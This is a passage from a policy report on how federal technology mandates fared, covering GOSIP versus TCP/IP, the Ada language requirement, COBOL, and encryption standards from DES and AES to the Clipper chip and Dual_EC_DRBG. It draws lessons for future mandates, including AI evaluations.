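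But TCP/IP's lead was small in much of the market. In 1990 the internet connected about 3,000 networks and 200,000 computers; four years later it connected millions of computers. In one market survey of multinational companies' networks, TCP/IP carried 15% of traffic in 1989 and 18% in 1991, while OSI carried 2% and an estimated 4%. Roughly four-fifths used neither. Most large companies had therefore not yet committed to TCP/IP when GOSIP became compulsory, and OSI mainly had to displace the installed systems of IBM and other manufacturers there. The head start mattered more in universities and federal agencies, where TCP/IP was already well established.

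Maathuis and Smit doubt that lock-in played much part, because networks did switch protocols when a better one came along. One of their examples, the ARPANET's switch in 1983, is weak evidence because DARPA ordered everyone to move on the same day, which removed the coordination problem that keeps users where they are. Their other example, the Dutch university network SURFnet, is stronger. It had used X.25, an older telephone-company standard that ISO had absorbed into OSI, and in 1992 it added a backbone that ran IP directly. European governments favoured OSI at the time, so SURFnet published measurements showing that the new arrangement was nearly five times as fast as sending IP traffic over X.25. But SURFnet was joining the faster-growing network, so its move does not show that users would have left a large network for a better but smaller one.

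Maathuis and Smit mainly asked whether TCP/IP won because it was better. To avoid judging with hindsight, they collected what experts had written in technical magazines and reports while buyers were still choosing. The experts disagreed. In 1988 the network specialist William Stallings wrote that TCP/IP was getting "a little long in the tooth" and that its programs for email, file transfer and remote login were years behind their OSI equivalents. Other reviewers worried about the internet's weak security and, later, its shortage of addresses, which IPv6 was meant to fix. They also complained that OSI software was slow and bulky and that OSI had a confusing range of options. One article estimated that a full conformance test of a single OSI transport protocol would need 100 million scenarios. OSI's documents were also expensive, while anyone could download the TCP/IP standards for free.

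On balance the reviewers favoured TCP/IP, and Maathuis and Smit conclude that the case gives no evidence of third-degree path dependence, the avoidable kind that Liebowitz and Margolis consider rare. This finding is less decisive than it looks because several of the advantages they count for TCP/IP, such as widespread expertise and products that were ready on time, came from its head start rather than its design. They accept that reviewers may not always have separated these advantages from the merits of the design. Mulvenna and Boland describe the core protocols as similar, with IP nearly identical in function to its OSI counterpart and TCP very close to one of the five OSI transport protocols. TCP/IP was the better product to buy in 1990, but the evidence does not show that it would have been better if both systems had had equal numbers of users and equally mature software.

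Russell attributes OSI's failure to how its committees worked. Any interested party could take part, and each standard had to pass through four stages. Computer engineers wanted every packet to travel independently, while telephone engineers wanted a fixed path for each exchange, as in a phone call, and the committees adopted both. IBM's delegates, who had a business in closed networks to protect, skilfully exploited such disputes. In 1989 the OSI advocate Brian Carpenter received a standing ovation from a technical audience for a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?"

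Mulvenna and Boland support much of this account. They say that an OSI standard could take five years or more and that its developers, unlike those at the IETF, did not build working versions as they went, so they found mistakes late. Mulvenna had worked on GOSIP since the 1980s, so this is an admission from OSI's own side, although blaming the international committees also kept blame off NIST's purchasing rule. Slow committees explain why OSI products came late, but not why agencies left the products unused after buying them.

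Email helps to compare these explanations because OSI was unusually strong there. Its email standard, X.400, appeared in 1984, and the 1988 revision let users check who had sent a message and whether anyone had altered it. As late as 1994, an expert quoted by Maathuis and Smit called X.400 the only successful OSI product. Yet according to Mulvenna and Boland, vendors had not built most of the 1988 additions because demand was lacking. Internet email was cruder and at first carried only plain text, but it came with nearly every copy of Unix, and engineers later extended it to carry pictures and other files. By 1996 it was the most widely deployed messaging system. X.400 was a finished standard with richer features and a federal mandate, but it still lost to a simpler system that people already had, which fits the installed-base explanation better than the other two.

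### What documents and memories can establish

The official texts are reliable evidence of what agencies had to do, and they correct some later accounts. Russell, for example, writes that the 1988 mandate required OSI to "be used" in all computers that agencies bought, but the standard covered only purchasing. The texts are much weaker evidence of what agencies did. The archive is most complete for agencies that waived GOSIP, because they had to send the decision to NIST, notify Congress and publish a notice. It has almost nothing on agencies that bought the software and ignored it, because they left the same purchasing records as agencies that relied on it every day.

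Participants can fill some of this gap, but they disagree even about well-attended public events. In 1992 the internet's governing board proposed an OSI protocol as the basis for the next version of IP, and engineers revolted. Russell treats the revolt as prejudice against anything from OSI. Crocker, a member of the IETF's steering group at the time, calls that a gross mischaracterisation in a message titled *OSI* (2013). As Crocker remembers it, the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance of winning, and the engineers objected because the board had chosen it before they had finished comparing the candidates. The two accounts agree on what happened but differ about why. Many of those telling these stories worked on the winning side, and may remember the result as more inevitable than it seemed in 1988.

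### Lock-in, vendor resistance and technical pace

Lock-in probably hurt GOSIP, but mainly because OSI was late. Each year without usable OSI products, more organisations installed TCP/IP in the meantime, as the Corporation for Open Systems had done, and OSI would later have had to replace it. Federal purchasing power could have offset this only if agencies had used the OSI software they bought. Much of it apparently went unused, so GOSIP moved too few users to be a good test of whether a government can tip a market.

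The evidence for vendor resistance is strongest for the drafting stage, when IBM and the telephone companies shaped OSI to suit themselves. Once the mandate took effect, vendors had their products tested and sold them to agencies, but they had little reason to encourage customers to switch because they could profit from GOSIP orders without doing so. Mulvenna and Boland observed in 1996 that many users were still locked in to one manufacturer's systems, a situation "not entirely unpleasing to their vendors".

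The TCP/IP mandate accommodated rapid technical change better than GOSIP did. DARPA's order covered the protocols that connected computers, and users were free to build anything on top. When the web became popular after 1993, it ran on TCP/IP without any change to a federal rule. GOSIP prescribed the applications as well, and NIST allowed about 18 months between publishing a new version and making its additions compulsory. NIST planned to add directory services, which look up users and their addresses, in a third version due in 1992, but abandoned the mandate before that version became a federal standard.

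## The Ada programming language: an expert audit of a failing requirement

Ada is a programming language that the Defense Department commissioned in the 1970s for software in weapons, aircraft and command systems. The department required it for new critical projects from 1984, extended the rule to nearly all its software in 1987, and dropped it in 1997. Unlike GOSIP, which only obliged agencies to buy a technology, the Ada rule required projects to write their code in Ada or obtain a waiver. The fullest account of how the rule worked is the National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997), which the Pentagon requested when the rule was already failing. The council advises the government on science and technology, and its committee took evidence from defence officials, contractors and software companies.

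### Too many languages

In the early 1970s each military service had its own programming languages, and contractors had invented others for single projects. Nobody counted them all, but the National Research Council repeats a common estimate of at least 450 languages and dialects, and GAO's *Programming Language* (1989) puts the number at over 300. Each language needed trained staff and its own compiler, the program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. Often only the company that had built a system could maintain it, which made it hard for the department to change suppliers. From 1968 to 1973 the cost of the department's computer systems rose by 51%, although hardware was becoming much cheaper.

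The idea of a standard language predated Ada. Haverty and Patrick (1963), in *Programming Languages and Standardization in Command and Control*, a RAND study for the Air Force, considered one for command systems and answered "not now". They first wanted agreement on basics such as character sets, a mature technology, and long experience among users. They also pointed out that writing code took only about 30% of the time in a large programming job, so a better language could solve only part of the problem.

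By the mid-1970s the department believed that a common language was feasible, but no existing one met its needs. In 1977 it hired four companies to produce competing designs. Two years later it chose the design by Jean Ichbiah's team at Cii-Honeywell Bull, and that design became Ada. GAO (1983) published an estimate that a single standard language could save $1.5 billion a year.

### From a memorandum to an act of Congress

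In June 1983 Under Secretary of Defense Richard DeLauer ordered projects to use Ada for new "mission-critical" software, starting in 1984. The supporting tools were not ready, and the services kept awarding many contracts for software in other languages. A stronger directive in 1987 made Ada the single language for intelligence, command and weapons systems, and required it everywhere else unless another approved language would cost less over the system's life.

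Congress still thought too many projects were avoiding Ada, so it wrote the rule into the 1991 defence appropriations act. From June 1991, all the department's software had to be in Ada "where cost effective", unless a designated official granted an exemption. GAO's *Programming Language* (1991) found that the services disagreed about what needed a waiver. Their policies ranged from requiring one for any code in another language to requiring one only if such code exceeded a set share of the total.

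The department was not checking whether Ada was producing the expected savings. When GAO asked for a list of Ada projects in 1987, it received 123 names and then found at least 75 more projects. GAO found no project designed to measure Ada's long-term savings, although the department had by then spent about $201 million on three organisations that promoted Ada or better software methods. In December 1987, the Under Secretary of the Army told an Ada exposition that he had not yet seen convincing evidence that the language reduced costs.

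### Waivers that few projects requested

The department granted only 31 waivers between 1992 and the committee's inquiry in 1996, 14 each to the Navy and the Air Force and three to the Army. With so few waivers, almost all new software would have been in Ada if projects had been following the rule. A survey of large defence programmes suggested that it was not. The National Research Council reports that in 1994 Ada made up 33% of the mission-critical code written in third-generation languages (general-purpose languages such as Ada, C and Fortran). Other approved languages made up 37%, and C, which the department had never approved, made up 22%. The committee concluded that many projects had ignored or manipulated the waiver process.

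The survey included old systems, and some of their code predated the rule, so Ada's one-third share is weaker evidence of evasion than it looks. Commercial products and software that contractors maintained themselves also did not need waivers. The C code is harder to explain, because officially a project could get a waiver only for a language on the approved list, and C was not on it.

People on both sides agreed that enforcement was weak. According to Route Fifty's *Unlock Ada's grip on DOD, report urges* (1996), no Pentagon official had cracked down on developers who used other languages without permission. Keller, a journalist covering military electronics, quotes Ralph Crafts of the Ada vendor OC Systems as saying, "We haven't had an enforced mandate". Crafts had a commercial reason to blame enforcement rather than the language, but the waiver count supports his claim.

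Officials approved most waiver requests, but managers told the committee that they were afraid to ask because a request might reflect badly on them. As a result, some used another language without requesting a waiver. Others used Ada where it made little sense, and turned down good tools for designing on-screen displays because the tools did not produce Ada code. The National Research Council also judged that the offices responsible for waivers lacked the expertise to assess all the requests that full compliance would have brought. Any mandate with exemptions, including one for AI evaluations, needs enough qualified people to decide who should receive them.

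The conformance tests for compilers created another problem. A project could use only a compiler that had passed a set of more than 3,000 tests, which officials updated every 18 months, and certificates expired. Eachus (1997), an engineer at the research organisation MITRE, wrote in a newsgroup post that when the only Ada compiler for a machine had an expired certificate, a project could not use it, but officials were reluctant to grant a waiver because an Ada compiler existed. The tests checked only whether a compiler translated Ada correctly, so a slow compiler that produced bloated programs could pass.

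The department did end up with fewer languages, its original aim. The 1994 survey, whose abstract Wheeler reproduces, found 37 third-generation languages in use. That number is not directly comparable with the earlier 450, which was a rough estimate that included dialects, because the survey covered only large programmes. The committee also partly credited the computer industry, which was introducing fewer new types of machine that would each have needed their own low-level language.

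### Why business did not follow

Few private companies adopted Ada. The National Research Council cites an estimate that Ada accounted for about 2% of all computer applications in the United States and that fewer than 5% of professional programmers used it. In the job advertisements its committee reviewed from two newspapers, Ada made up less than 3% of the mentions of programming languages and tools, while C and C++ each made up more than 23%.

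For several years after Ada's release in 1980, no compiler was good enough for serious work, and the early ones were large, slow, unreliable and expensive. C compilers were easier to write and sold in larger numbers, so when a new microprocessor appeared, a C compiler usually came first and an Ada compiler often came last. By 1996 Ada compilers were as good as their rivals, and one was free. But many organisations had tried Ada in the mid-1980s, rejected it and invested in other languages. They were locked in and unwilling to reconsider, so Ada's early weaknesses permanently limited its use, even though some of them had been fixed.

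Ada programs also connected poorly to commercial software. By the 1990s developers were assembling systems from ready-made databases, networking software and display tools. Their vendors supplied an interface for C programs, while an Ada version might arrive months or years later and cost more. Some early Ada systems were designed for machines that ran only Ada software, which was more realistic for a missile than for an office computer.

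Programmers had their own reasons to avoid Ada. Defence companies were laying people off, and experience in C++ or Java was more useful to an engineer who might soon need a civilian job. Only 6 of the 53 top-ranked university computer science programmes taught Ada, including one of the top ten. The number of institutions offering Ada courses had grown by 47% in three years, but from a small base.

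The growth of the commercial market was behind all this. The Pentagon was buying more software than ever, but private demand had grown much faster, so the Pentagon's share of the market had shrunk. In the tipping model, the government was below the threshold and falling further below it each year. Its purchases could sustain a small Ada industry, with sales of about $200 million a year, but they could not make Ada the language that other companies expected their suppliers to support.

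Personal computers and the web transformed office software but had little effect on programs that control machinery in real time, and Ada stayed strong in those programs, even outside defence. Boeing's commercial aircraft division chose Ada in 1985, after the 757 and 767 had left it with too many languages, and about 70% of the new code on the 777 was in Ada. Ada did spread to industry, but only to work that closely resembled the Pentagon's own. These exceptions indicate that technical change hurt Ada most where it created a large supply of commercial software written in other languages.

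Vendor resistance explains less of the mandate's failure. Most software companies did not fight the mandate, but they saw too little demand for Ada to justify supporting it. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents defence contractors, wanted the mandate to end, though it said its members had benefited greatly from Ada.

### The evidence that Ada was better

The National Research Council admitted that it had no strong data on whether Ada improved projects. Companies kept most of the records private and counted lines of code, effort and defects differently. Perhaps only the successful projects had reported. The committee considered the numbers insufficient on their own, so it also relied on expert judgement and anecdotes.

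The audit's best evidence was a 1995 study by Zeigler of a large project that developed compilers and programming tools, with more than a million lines each of Ada and C. After an adjustment for Ada's wordier style, C cost 1.37 times as much per feature and had 5.9 times as many defects. But the programmers were unusually experienced, so the result may not apply to an average contractor. NASA's software laboratory found less than half as many defects in Ada code as in Fortran. Its Ada teams also reused more code, which made their projects cheaper, but Fortran teams achieved similar gains once they copied the method. At Boeing, the number of problems in a system did not correlate with its programming language.

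Another data set, compiled by Reifer, covered 190 projects. A line of Ada cost less than a line of C in weapons systems ($150 against $175) but more in military information systems ($30 against $25). Ada had fewer defects in both. These figures fit the committee's view that Ada was worth requiring for weapons but not for payroll, though a line of code does different amounts of work in different languages. The committee considered the evidence strong enough to conclude that Ada reduced defects, but not that it reduced costs.

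According to a note in the report, two of the committee's members came from Rational and Intermetrics, firms that sold Ada products. None came from the military. The committee still recommended a much narrower mandate, and Crafts called the report a public relations disaster for Ada, so the vendors' interest did not control the outcome. Even so, the findings that went against that interest, on evasion and poor commercial uptake, deserve more trust than the finding that Ada needed a subsidy.

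### Fund it or drop it

The National Research Council recommended that the Pentagon keep requiring Ada for "warfighting" software, such as weapon control, electronic warfare and battle management, and end the requirement for everything else. It also wanted the Pentagon to spend about $15 million a year on Ada or drop the requirement entirely. The Pentagon instead planned to cut its annual support from $10 million to almost nothing by the end of 1997 while keeping the mandate in force.

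The department already had nearly 50 million lines of Ada code in weapons and other critical systems, and could not translate it quickly or cheaply. If the companies that made Ada tools left the market, the department would have to maintain the tools itself. The National Research Council proposed spending $8 million a year on tools and technology for warfighting software, including $5 million for projects co-funded with industry, and smaller sums on university courses, interfaces to commercial products and data on how well each language performed. Its committee also wanted to replace waivers with a review of each project's whole engineering plan, so that experts would consider the language alongside the design and the choice of commercial components.

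On April 29, 1997, Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary responsible for the policy, ended the requirement for all software, including weapons software. Paige (1997), in *Use of the Ada Programming Language*, cited the council's report but did not keep the exception the council had recommended. Projects were to choose a language on engineering grounds and to consider Ada among others. Brown (1997), in *Weight of 1997-04-29 Paige Memo*, confirmed that projects no longer needed waivers. Keller reports that Paige thought engineers resented Ada because it was compulsory and would be more willing to accept its benefits if the department only recommended it.

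The budget for fiscal 1998 also included nothing for the Ada Joint Program Office, which had managed the language since 1980 and had recently cost about $4 million a year. Route Fifty's *It's curtains for the Ada Joint Program Office* describes the plan to close it in September 1998 and hand compiler testing to an association of Ada vendors. John Hamilton, a former head of the office, warned that vendors were ill-equipped to settle the disputes that testing produced. The Senate Armed Services Committee objected that the council had recommended $15 million. Anthony Valletta, then the acting assistant secretary, told Congress that Ada was "a commercial success" and no longer depended on government projects. The council had found the opposite. Dropping the mandate was one of the council's two options, but the 50 million lines of existing code still needed compilers and people who understood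 the code.

### COBOL and the duty to supply a compiler

The Pentagon had more success with COBOL, an earlier common language it backed. In May 1959 it hosted a meeting of computer makers and users to plan a language for business data processing. Six manufacturers helped design it, and the specification was ready in January 1960. Banks, insurers and government offices adopted COBOL, and many still run programs written in it.

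In two popular accounts of the purchasing rule, manufacturers had to supply a COBOL compiler, but nobody had to write programs with it. According to the McGovern Foundation's *June 21, 1967*, by 1960 the department refused to buy or lease any computer without a COBOL compiler. Technology Decisions' *'Stopgap' programming language, COBOL, turns 60* describes a softer rule, under which manufacturers had to provide COBOL unless they could prove they deserved an exception. Both accounts were written decades later, and 1960 seems early for a complete ban, since the first COBOL program ran only that August.

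This was no stricter than GOSIP, but once a manufacturer had written a compiler to win Pentagon orders, it could offer the same compiler to every business that bought the same machine. The Ada mandate put the burden on defence contractors' programmers instead, and a private company that wanted to try Ada had to find and pay for a compiler itself.

COBOL's history also casts doubt on some explanations for Ada's failure. Its first compilers were terrible too, and a Navy evaluation in 1962 found that they translated between 3 and 11 statements a minute. Universities never embraced it, as the National Research Council acknowledges. It also lacked the maturity and long experience that Haverty and Patrick required of a standard. But COBOL had no entrenched rival in business computing, and the Pentagon, with 225 computers running and 175 on order in 1959, was a very large customer in a small market.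 By the time Ada's compilers were usable, C was already spreading and the Pentagon mattered less as a customer. It is uncertain how much the COBOL rule itself achieved, because all the manufacturers involved in the design had announced compilers by September 1960, and some might have built them without the rule.

### Advice on memory-safe languages

Federal agencies are again trying to influence which programming languages people use, this time favoring memory-safe languages for security. These languages stop a program from reading or writing outside the memory set aside for it, an error that causes many security flaws in C and C++. Ada has long had some of these protections. In 1997 the National Research Council credited Ada and Java with automatic checks on array limits and empty pointers, and warned that pointers were more error-prone in C and C++.

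In November 2022 the National Security Agency advised organisations to move to memory-safe languages where possible, and it has since listed Ada as one. CISA and the FBI went further in October 2024, calling it dangerous to start new products for critical infrastructure in C or C++ when a safer language was readily available. They also asked makers of existing products to publish a plan for memory safety by January 2026. Neither document is binding, and the one from CISA and the FBI states that it imposes no requirement. The advice avoids two of the Ada mandate's problems, because developers can choose among several popular languages and need no waiver to use another, but suppliers are free to ignore it.

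## Encryption standards: histories and cost estimates from DES to AES and the Clipper chip

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Both ends of a connection need the same encryption algorithm, the procedure for scrambling the data, so a standard algorithm has network effects, much as a network protocol does. The algorithm also has to be secure, but few buyers can check that themselves, so they have to rely on whoever chose it or on the experts who have tried to break it. The federal government published two standard algorithms that spread around the world, DES in 1977 and the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001. In between, it promoted the Clipper chip, which hardly anyone outside government bought.

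### From a public call to the banks' networks

When the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, began its computer security programme in 1972, nearly all encryption expertise was in military and intelligence agencies. The few commercial products were incompatible. In May 1973 the bureau invited anyone to submit an algorithm. It wanted one whose security depended only on the key, so that it could publish everything else. No submission met its criteria, but a second call in August 1974 brought one from IBM, which had been developing encryption for banks.

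*The Economic Impacts of NIST's Data Encryption Standard (DES) Program* (Leech and Chinworth, 2001) describes an argument inside IBM over whether to keep the algorithm that became DES proprietary. Doing so would have given IBM an advantage in cash machines. Others at the company compared encryption to a seat belt, which people would accept more readily if every manufacturer offered it, and they expected the whole market for electronic transactions to grow. IBM had also designed an efficient chip to run the algorithm. It agreed to license the patent royalty-free. The Commerce Department approved DES in November 1976, and the National Bureau of Standards published it as FIPS 46 in January 1977.

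The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates voluntary industry standards, adopted the DES algorithm in 1981. The banking industry's standards committee then used it in rules for authenticating payment messages, protecting customers' PINs and managing keys. In 1984 a Treasury directive required federal electronic funds transfers to carry a DES-based authentication code by June 1988. Some of the banks' later use of DES was therefore compulsory and does not count as diffusion. But the industry had started writing its own DES standards before the Treasury acted, and those standards also applied to cash machines and private payments, which the directive did not cover.

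In the early 1990s the two main American systems for large payments used DES to protect messages worth $1 trillion to $2 trillion a day. In 1997, 46% of the roughly 1,600 encryption products on sale worldwide included DES.

### A short key that was hard to replace

The bureau had asked the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, to evaluate IBM's algorithm. The NSA recommended changes to the algorithm's substitution tables, which do much of the scrambling, but did not publicly explain the changes. The key also shrank from 128 bits in IBM's earlier work to 56. Some critics suspected that the NSA had weakened the algorithm or built in a secret way to read messages.

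Their other objection, which did not depend on suspicion of the NSA, was that the key was too short. A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶ possible values, about 72 quadrillion, and an attacker would on average have to try half of them to find the right one. The cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman argued in 1977 that faster computers would soon make such a search practical. The bureau replied that DES was safe for its expected life and that it would review the standard every five years. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, the critics answered that data would stay sensitive for longer than that, and that DES would be very hard to change once many people used it.

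The changes to the DES tables, which critics had distrusted, turned out to protect the cipher against attacks that were not publicly known in 1977. The critics were right that the key was too short. In 1997 a large network of computers found a DES key in about five months. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for about $130,000 that could find one in 4.5 days on average.

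The government could have replaced DES earlier, at one of the five-yearly reviews, but users wanted to keep it. At the second review, 31 of 33 comments supported keeping the standard. In 1992 banks said they would suffer severe injury if NIST dropped it. Hellman had warned fifteen years earlier that the key was too short, but even he told NIST in 1992 that failing to renew DES would probably throw the market back into confusion. He considered an abrupt end to the standard worse than keeping it for a while.

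Much of the difficulty was in hardware. The number of American cash machines grew from about 4,000 in 1975 to 200,000 in 1997, and most relied on DES. The usual replacement was Triple DES, which runs the same algorithm three times with two or three keys. The longer keys affected every device that accepted or relayed a PIN, every program that communicated with those devices, and every database that stored keys. *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996‐2017* (Leech, Ferris and Scott, 2018) cites cost estimates of $700 to $2,000 per cash machine. Federal agencies could use single DES until 2005, and in 2009 the banking standards committee was still worried about companies that had not switched.

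### An open competition

NIST began planning a successor to DES in 1996. Alternatives such as Blowfish, IDEA and RC5 existed, but none had displaced DES. In September 1997 NIST announced an open international competition, rather than choosing an algorithm with the NSA's advice as it had in the 1970s. The new algorithm had to be public and royalty-free, with keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the 1998 machine would need more than 10¹⁹ years to search for a 128-bit key.

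Of 21 entries, 15 met the minimum requirements, and their designers came from 12 countries. NIST published the designs and invited everyone to attack them, and competitors had a strong incentive to find flaws in rival designs. It held conferences in California and Rome, narrowed the field to five in August 1999, and took another round of public comments. In October 2000 it chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and in 2001 it published the algorithm as FIPS 197.

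NIST rated Rijndael's security margin "adequate" and those of three other finalists "high", but preferred Rijndael for its speed and low memory use on everything from large computers to smart cards. Outsiders could dispute that trade-off, but NIST had published its reasons and the analysis behind them. The NSA contributed 13 person-years of analysis, by one estimate, but its judgement was now one among many. Because the winning design was foreign, it was also harder to believe that American intelligence had built a weakness into the standard. European and Japanese government lists of recommended algorithms later included AES.

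Organisations were still slow to adopt AES. Private organisations that answered a 2018 survey had, on average, first used AES in their data centres in 2010 and adopted it in their last data centres in 2014. Government respondents had started only about a year earlier. AES ran about six times as fast as three-key Triple DES, but because it was a different algorithm, switching to it required another round of upgrades. In banking and finance, 41% of respondents said that switching costs had been high, and those organisations took 5.2 years to complete the move, compared with 4.4 for the rest. From 1996, laws and card-industry rules also pushed health, finance and retail companies to encrypt data, but only federal agencies had to use NIST's algorithms.

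### What the standards were worth

NIST commissioned studies of the economic value of DES and AES, and David Leech was the lead author of both. Each compares what happened with a counterfactual in which the government had not set the standard, and counts the costs that users and suppliers avoided.

People in the industry thought that without DES, companies would have agreed on their own standard six months to six years later. Leech and Chinworth planned to ask equipment makers what such a delay would have cost. Companies that tested the first questionnaire said they could not answer questions about the 1970s, and a second, sent to about 45 people at 40 companies, brought no useful replies. Leech and Chinworth therefore relied on Federal Reserve data about banks' costs and assumed that without DES, the electronic deposits and withdrawals of those years would have been made on paper. They estimated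 that small banks in 1982 saved 24 cents per electronic deposit and 4 cents per electronic withdrawal, or about $10,400 per bank and $140 million across 13,480 banks.

Three years of such savings produced a benefit-cost ratio of 58 to 1, and six years produced 145 to 1. Both figures overstate the benefits of DES. The Federal Reserve did not separate electronic from paper transactions until the 1990s, so the study applied later cost ratios to the earlier years, which by its own account inflates the savings. It also attributes all electronic banking from January 1977 to DES, although the standard took effect that July and banks already had more than 5,000 cash machines in 1976. The assumed delay matters just as much. With a delay of six months, the shortest that industry representatives suggested, the study's own numbers give a ratio of about 9 to 1.

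For the AES study, Leech and colleagues sent questionnaires to federal and state officials and to companies with validated products, and 11 professional associations invited their members to take part. Between February and April 2018, 169 people responded, but only 74 gave enough information to calculate a benefit in dollars. Of these, 37 worked for encryption suppliers or as independent experts, 33 for private users and four for government. Nobody could calculate a response rate, because the associations controlled their own mailing lists. Respondents read in the introduction that NIST valued such studies because they "demonstrate the effectiveness of its programs", which may have discouraged low estimates.

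Leech and colleagues asked respondents to imagine 2017 without AES. A data-centre manager might report the current encryption budget and estimate how many times larger it would have to be with slower algorithms. Suppliers estimated the extra testing they would have done and the sales they would have lost. Leech and colleagues converted the answers into yearly savings, which rose from $1.8 million in 1998 to $399 million in 2017, and compared them with NIST's spending, about $2.7 million in a typical year. With both discounted at 7% a year, the ratio of savings to spending for the 74 respondents was 29 to 1.

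The larger ratios come from two extrapolations. The first used a statistical model to predict the benefits of the other 95 respondents from their industry and type of organisation. The second scaled up respondents' benefits to cover seven sectors of the economy, based on employment. For example, if the respondents in a sector employed 1% of its workers, the study multiplied their benefits by 100.

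| Who is counted | Benefits, valued in 2017 | Benefits per dollar of NIST's costs |
|---|---|---|
| 74 respondents with usable figures | $3.6 billion | 29 |
| All 169 respondents | $8.9 billion | 70 |
| Seven sectors of the economy | $250.6 billion | 1,976 |

Health care accounts for $124 billion of the last total, almost half. That amount is based on 13 respondents whose organisations employed 0.45% of the sector's workers, so each dollar of their estimated benefits was scaled up to $224. The method assumes that a small clinic or nursing home gained as much per employee as organisations whose technology managers answered a long questionnaire about encryption. The $23 billion estimate for education is based on 12 respondents. The study presents its estimates as lower bounds, but an appendix describes them as "subject to great uncertainty" and states that the true benefits could be much lower.

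The 29-to-1 ratio deserves more trust because it counts only users who reported a benefit. It leaves out most of the economy, so it understates total value, but other choices push it up. It compares users' gains with NIST's spending alone and leaves out what those users paid to switch. It also depends on how long the effects of not having AES would have lasted. In the study's scenario, companies would have used a confusing mix of rival algorithms until about 2005, when something like the Japanese algorithm Camellia might have become standard. The study counts savings up to 2017 on the grounds that some problems would have continued. Counting savings only through the end of 2005 would lower the ratio to about 5 to 1. AES very probably repaid its modest cost to NIST, but neither $250 billion nor any other total is a reliable measure of its value.

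### The Clipper chip

In April 1993, while DES was still the federal standard, the White House announced Clipper, a chip for encrypting telephone calls. AT&T had developed a device that would let customers encrypt their calls with DES, and law enforcement agencies feared it would make wiretaps useless. The government persuaded AT&T to use Clipper instead of DES.

Clipper used key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the key. The government programmed a permanent key into each chip, split it into two parts, and gave one part to NIST and the other to a Treasury office. For each call, the two devices agreed on a temporary key. The chip then transmitted its serial number and a copy of the temporary key encrypted with its permanent key. Investigators with legal authority could record the call, use the serial number to obtain both parts of the permanent key, and decrypt the temporary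 key and then the conversation.

The algorithm, Skipjack, was classified. Its 80-bit key had about 17 million times as many possible values as a DES key. The government let five outside experts examine it, including Walter Tuchman, who had led the design of DES at IBM, and they found no significant weakness. But nobody else could check their work, and no company could build its own version.

NIST received more than 300 public comments on the proposed standard, almost all hostile, but issued it anyway as FIPS 185 in February 1994. Agencies did not have to use it, so to promote it the government relied on its own orders and on a promise to let companies export Clipper products while it restricted exports of other strong encryption. The Justice Department ordered about 9,000 of AT&T's devices, but private customers bought very few.

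Later in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, showed that a determined user could make the escrow data useless to investigators while still encrypting calls with Skipjack. The people investigators most wanted to hear could therefore avoid being wiretapped, while ordinary customers still had to accept that the government held their keys. But buyers had shown little interest even before Blaze published, so the flaw was probably not decisive. The government's later escrow proposals also failed, and it declassified Skipjack in 1998.

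### A suspect standard that did spread

Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so every encryption product needs a source of random numbers. In 2006 NIST published a set of approved random number generators that included Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had championed. It was much slower than the alternatives, and it relied on two fixed numbers whose origin nobody had explained. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that whoever chose those numbers could know a secret relationship between them, and could use it to predict the generator's output and work out its users' encryption keys.

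NIST kept Dual_EC_DRBG on its list of approved generators for six more years. Encryption products needed an approved generator to pass federal validation, which gave suppliers a reason to include the ones on the list. The security company RSA had already made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in a widely used software toolkit. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, strengthened the suspicion of a back door, and NIST advised everyone to stop using the generator. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made the generator the toolkit's default. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA held the secret.

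Parties other than American intelligence could also exploit the generator. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls, which used the same generator. Researchers established that an intruder had replaced one of the fixed numbers and so could have decrypted customers' traffic. In this case the mandate's spread into commercial products was itself the failure, and wider adoption would have done more harm. Nominal compliance protected some users. OpenSSL, a free encryption library, had included the generator in its validated version, but in 2013 its developers discovered that a bug prevented it from working at all. No users had complained about the bug, presumably because none had used the generator.

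### How much trust explains

Customers' distrust of government-held keys best explains the rejection of Clipper. Lock-in doesn't explain it, because few private customers had encrypted telephones to replace, and Clipper wasn't technically outdated, since its algorithm was stronger than DES. Software companies also resisted Clipper, but they did so because they feared that distrustful foreign customers would refuse products to which the US government held the keys. The best contrast is AES, which came from the same agency only seven years later with a public algorithm and no escrowed keys, and which foreign governments accepted.

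Clipper's failure can also be explained without distrust. The government said openly that it could obtain the keys, so even customers who fully trusted officials were being asked to pay for a feature that served someone else. Clipper differed from AES in several other ways, including its need for special hardware. The history of DES supports this explanation, since banks adopted DES even though many specialists suspected the NSA of tampering with it. Banks mainly needed protection from thieves, and a back door known only to an intelligence agency would have mattered less to them than to a foreign ministry.

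Trust therefore explains who was willing to accept these standards, especially abroad, better than lock-in, vendor resistance or technical change does. It explains much less about how quickly adopters switched. AES had few serious critics but still took most of a decade to reach the average data centre, because existing equipment ran DES or Triple DES. Lock-in determined how long people kept using DES after advances in computing had made it unsafe.

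Dual_EC_DRBG shows why trust should not be a goal in itself. Buyers relied on NIST's approval but had less reason to do so than they thought. NIST had published the generator's specification, as it had with AES, but it had not compared the generator with rival designs in a competition, and it did not act on the 2007 warning. A government that wants outsiders to have good reason to trust a test or standard has to let them examine it and then respond to what they find.

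Even a well-examined algorithm may eventually fail, so organisations need to be able to replace it. At a National Academies workshop cited by Leech and colleagues, a participant from Citigroup estimated that replacing a widely deployed system would take at least three years with a tested successor ready, and ten or more without one. AI may make that pace too slow. In a joint statement of December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to their recent cryptography findings, which include weaknesses they had reported to the government. If AI systems keep finding such weaknesses, a standard that takes a decade to replace will leave its users exposed for much of that time, as DES did.

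## Mandated security evaluations: certification records from the Orange Book to FIPS 140

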